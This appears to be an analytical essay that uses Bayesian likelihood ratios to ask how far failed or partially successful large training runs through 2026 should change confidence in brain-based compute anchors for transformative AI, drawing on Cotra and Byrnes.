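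The last column takes both hypotheses into account. After failure up to 10^26, for example, the next OOM holds 19% of H1's original probability and 5% of H0's, an average of 12%. Dividing by the 77% that remains beyond 10^26 gives 16%. This chance doubles between 10^24 and 10^26, even though H1 has become less likely, because the next OOM now covers the densest part of H1. So a person can become less confident that the brain is a good guide and still expect success sooner. The chance for the next OOM begins to fall only once compute is well past the center.

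The ratio depends most on where H1 is centered. Someone who takes the reference at face value and centers H1 on 10^24 FLOP gets a ratio of 0.16/0.85, or 0.19, for failure up to 10^26. That is slightly harsh on H1, because 31% of its distribution lies below 10^23, where H0 puts no probability. Someone who adopted this distribution in 2020, already knowing that 10^23 FLOP had not been enough, should use 0.27.

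A wider distribution is harder to refute. With Cotra's standard deviation of 5 instead of 2, a center of 10^27 and everything below 10^23 removed, failure up to 10^30 gives a ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.10 in the table. But a distribution that wide also gave little reason to expect AI soon.

### Cotra's update against low values

Cotra made a version of this update in 2020. She started from AlphaStar's training run, the largest of 2019, which used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Companies could have paid far more. At Cotra's optimistic price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion, a small sum for a model that would raise world economic growth from 3% to 30% a year. If 10^27 FLOP had been enough to train such a model, somebody should have noticed and bought the compute, or AI companies should at least have been worth much more than they were.

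This argument is about what companies could afford, so it also applies, though less strongly, to larger amounts of compute than they had tried. Cotra therefore removed all the probability from amounts below 10^23 FLOP and none from amounts above 10^27. Between those amounts, the share she kept rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so she kept half the probability at 10^25.

By Cotra's count, this removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of the others'. A symmetric normal distribution with the same center and spread would have lost 35%, so 30% looks about right. Cotra calls this almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, which is too strong. Losing 30% multiplies the anchor's weight by 0.7, which would lower a weight of 7% to about 5%. Most of Cotra's doubt about this anchor must have come from the other objections.

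The market argument adds less in 2026, because companies now spend billions of dollars on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. A 10^27 FLOP training run would have cost about that much in 2020, when nobody bought one, although Anthropic's bill covers much more than one training run. The gap between what developers have tried and what they could afford has shrunk from more than three orders of magnitude to perhaps one.

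### If nobody has the right algorithm

Byrnes rejects the update altogether because he assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm nobody has discovered: "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." If an enormous training run uses the wrong algorithm, its failure is no evidence about how much compute the right one needs.

We can put this into the calculation with one more number. Let a be the probability that developers have had the right algorithm and tried it at the scale in question. If F1 and F0 are the probabilities under H1 and H0 that the target is at or below c, the likelihood ratio becomes

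(1 − a × F1)/(1 − a × F0)

Setting a = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting a = 0 gives 1, which is Byrnes's position. The table centers H1 on 10^24, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

| Chance that developers had the right algorithm (a) | Ratio after failure up to 10^26 | Ratio after failure up to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

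The ratio cannot fall below 1 − a, however large the training runs become. With a = 0.5, two further OOMs of failure barely change it. Failure is instead evidence that developers lack the algorithm. Under H1, failure up to 10^26 lowers the probability that they have it from 50% to 14%.

Byrnes expects the right algorithm to need less than 10^24 FLOP, for the reasons he gives about replacing neurons with ordinary code. In a later post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a human-level AI, and gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could do it. If no algorithm were missing, failure up to 10^26 FLOP would be strong evidence against this view, with a ratio of 0.03 if H1 is centered on 10^22.

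If compute has been sufficient for years, then we can't use its growth to predict when AI will arrive, because the date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks it plausible, meaning a probability above 25%, that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the discovery and would cost less than $10 million. He compares this with deep learning, which took seven years to get from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses three to six years for a new algorithm, since much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. The training itself might take only 140 days at AlphaStar's pace. None of these estimates depends on how close the largest training run is to 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes can still use the brain to estimate how much compute AI requires, but he can't also argue that AI must be near because computers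 are close to matching the brain.

Cotra and Byrnes disagree partly because they define the target quantity differently. Cotra was estimating the compute needed with 2020's methods, or with what researchers could add to them in a few years. On that definition, if an algorithm is missing, the target is very high, and a failed training run is a fair test. Byrnes means the compute needed once someone has the algorithm. The value of a should therefore be near 1 for a forecast about scaled-up deep learning, and low for a forecast about the brain's own method.

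### Training compute in December 2026

The size of the largest training runs is only roughly known. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. Grok 4's training run, the largest known at the time, used half that much compute, and GPT-6 Astra's comes close to 10^27 FLOP.

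Some of the strongest models used much less. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" allows exceptions, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

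These are amounts of raw compute. Cotra's 10^27, by contrast, is what a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. A fair comparison has to credit the newer models with six years of better algorithms. At the threefold annual rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, the credit is

log10(3^6) = log10(729) = 2.9 OOMs

| Training run | Raw compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, 2020 base (FLOP) |
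|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 | below 10^28.9 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 10^29.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Nesov's guess | 3 × 10^26 | 10^29.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 10^29.9 |

The first row is probably too low, because the table uses the same average efficiency for every developer. If a model trained on 10^26 FLOP performs as well as a rival model trained on 10^27 FLOP, its algorithms are ten times as efficient and the two models have the same effective compute.

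The conversion is also rough because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, a change of architecture improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 times at 10^25. No single factor then converts 2026 compute into 2020 compute at every scale. Nobody has trained a model on 10^30 FLOP with 2020's algorithms, so the conversion can't be checked at that scale. The credit would be 1.8 OOMs if efficiency had only doubled each year, and 3.6 OOMs if it had quadrupled.

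Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty. Developers often track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of how to solve science problems and write code. An efficiency estimate based on loss alone would therefore miss some progress.

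Raw compute is the right quantity for asking whether AI now learns as efficiently as a person. A brain reaches adulthood on 10^24 FLOP. If 10^27 is still not enough for a machine, today's algorithms are at least three OOMs less efficient than the brain's, on Carlsmith's estimate. Effective compute is the right quantity for asking whether a forecast stated in 2020 FLOP has failed. With the target still unreached, each comparison gives a similar answer:

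| Comparison | Level passed (FLOP) | Center of H1 (FLOP) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute against the brain | 10^27 | 10^24 | 0.08 |
| Effective compute against Cotra's adjusted estimate | 10^30 | 10^27 | 0.10 |
| Mismatched: raw compute against the adjusted estimate | 10^27 | 10^27 | 0.63 |
| Mismatched: effective compute against the brain | 10^30 | 10^24 | 0.002 |

The two proper comparisons agree because Cotra's penalty for inefficient algorithms was three OOMs, and six years of progress have removed almost exactly that much. If Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor were right, 10^24 FLOP of raw compute would now be about enough. The mismatched comparisons are easy to make by accident, and they make the same facts look like either almost no evidence or overwhelming evidence. The proper figure of 0.10 is uncertain, since it would be 0.26 if efficiency had doubled each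 year and 0.06 if it had quadrupled.

Developers could also have tried larger runs than they did. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, describes a site that could complete more than 20 such runs every month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three months at that site would have provided more than 10^27. Companies use much of this capacity for experiments and for serving customers. Under Cotra's market argument, their choice not to do one enormous training run would be weak evidence that it wouldn't have been enough. But we would also expect that choice if better algorithms were currently a cheaper way to improve a model.

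### Whether anyone has reached the target

These ratios all apply to the case of failure, which was a safe assumption in 2020. By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they were doing a growing share of AI research. If that counts as success, passing the reference has to be scored differently.

The direction of the update depends on how success is defined. If someone decides that AI reached the target during 2026, when effective compute was between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP, the evidence is that the target lies in that interval. The probability of this is 9.2% under H1 centered on 10^27 and 5% under H0, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favor of the brain as a guide, which raises a 50% prior on H1 to 65%. If someone using a different definition decides that AI had still not reached the target at 10^30 FLOP, the same prior falls to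 9%.

Cotra's own definition was demanding, requiring a model that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. The world economy is not growing at anything like 30% a year, but growth takes time, so this is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Cotra imagined a model trained in 2020 doubling the economy by about 2024. If the full effect takes four years, only models from 2022 or earlier have had enough time to produce it. PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with two years of better algorithms, comes to 10^25.4 of effective compute, and failure up to that level gives a ratio of only 0.90. Some acceleration would presumably be visible in less than four years, but models released in 2026 are clearly too recent to judge by this definition.

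Karnofsky's definition, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, requires AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This is easier to test early because it concerns what AI can do rather than what the economy has done with it. People still do a good deal of that work, so AI has not met the definition, but it is hard to tell how far off it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have even less evidence.

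Ordinary work is another test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work and reported in November 2026 that none met the standard expected of an employee. The six included the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

| Definition of success | Reached by December 2026? | Where the target must lie (effective FLOP) | Likelihood ratio for H1 |
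|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that had long defeated mathematicians | Yes | 10^29 to 10^30 | 1.8 |
| Economic growth ten times as fast | Too early to test for recent models | Above 10^25.4 | 0.90 |
| Automating all research and development | No | Above 10^30 | 0.10 |
| Working to an employee's standard | No | Above 10^30 | 0.10 |

The row for mathematics should probably count for less than the others. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that playing chess far better than people takes a much smaller brain than an insect's. Before computers could play that well, many people thought chess drew on the whole of human intelligence. One ability can have a very different offset from the full range of human abilities, and mathematics might resemble chess more than it resembles running a laboratory. But mathematics is much closer to scientific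 research than chess is, so its row should still count for something.

Byrnes set his bar at an AI that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician and physicist John von Neumann did. He found it plausible that an enlarged language model could pass a weaker test of human-level ability and still need a new paradigm to reach that bar. By his standard, the recent successes of language models may concern a different target, and they neither confirm nor refute his estimate of the compute needed to match von Neumann.

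People outside the companies also see the results late. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model. A public test in December 2026 therefore measures a slightly earlier level of capability. This hardly affects the ratios, since a few months amount to only a fraction of an OOM, but it could matter when judging whether a definition has just been met.

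Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing what AI can do can make the update positive or negative. This is like choosing s after seeing the offset, except that there is no simple upper bound on the resulting error. It is safest to use the definition that came with the original forecast. For Cotra's lifetime anchor, that is the growth test, which has so far produced a much smaller update than one might expect from AI's failures at office work.

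### Scoring partial success

It is possible to update without first settling whether AI has reached the target. Suppose everyone agrees that it had not done so at 10^29 FLOP of effective compute, but they disagree about 10^30. Let r be how many times more probable the present evidence is if AI has reached the target than if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio for H1 is then

(0.092 × r + 0.067)/(0.05 × r + 0.65)

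The 0.092 and 0.05 are the probabilities of the last OOM under H1 and H0, and the 0.067 and 0.65 are the probabilities of everything beyond it. If the evidence doesn't help decide whether AI has reached the target, r is 1 and the ratio is 0.23, which is the penalty for failure up to 10^29. At r = 5 the ratio is 0.58. It reaches 1 only at r = 14, which for someone who began with even odds on H1 and H0 means being about 73% sure that AI has reached the target. Someone who is only 50% sure should therefore still lower their confidence in the brain as a guide.

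Ambiguous evidence like METR's probably has an r close to 1. A model's failure at an employee's tasks would have an r well below 1 if the target is replacing employees, but perhaps not if it is making discoveries.

A more informative method is to divide human work into many tasks, each with its own compute requirement. If those requirements are distributed as H1 describes, AI should manage 93% of the tasks by 10^30 FLOP. If they are distributed as H0 describes, it should manage 35%. Each task that AI can do multiplies the odds on H1 by 0.93/0.35, or 2.7, and each that it can't do multiplies them by 0.067/0.65, or 0.10. Because a failure shifts the odds more than a success, AI has to manage about 70% of the tasks before the evidence favors H1.

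Companies have begun to collect figures that could be used this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. This share would start to change long before the result of a pass-or-fail test does, and measuring it at different levels of compute would show how widely the requirements are spread.

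However, the multiplication is valid only for independent tasks, and one improvement in a model often makes it better at hundreds of tasks. The formula gives a ratio of 1.9 if AI can do three out of four tasks, but about 800 if it can do 30 out of 40 and all are treated as independent, although the share is the same. Until someone has measured how strongly performance on different tasks is correlated, a forecaster should probably count a few broad kinds of work instead of every task on a list.

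The pass-or-fail forecast for the next OOM needs a similar correction. After strict failure up to 10^30, the mixture gives a 13% chance of success in the next OOM, which is about one year's growth in effective compute. This figure is the same whether today's AI can do 60% of a researcher's work or none of it. Someone who believes it can do 60% should move some of the remaining probability towards the OOMs just ahead, whether or not they think the brain was ever a good guide.
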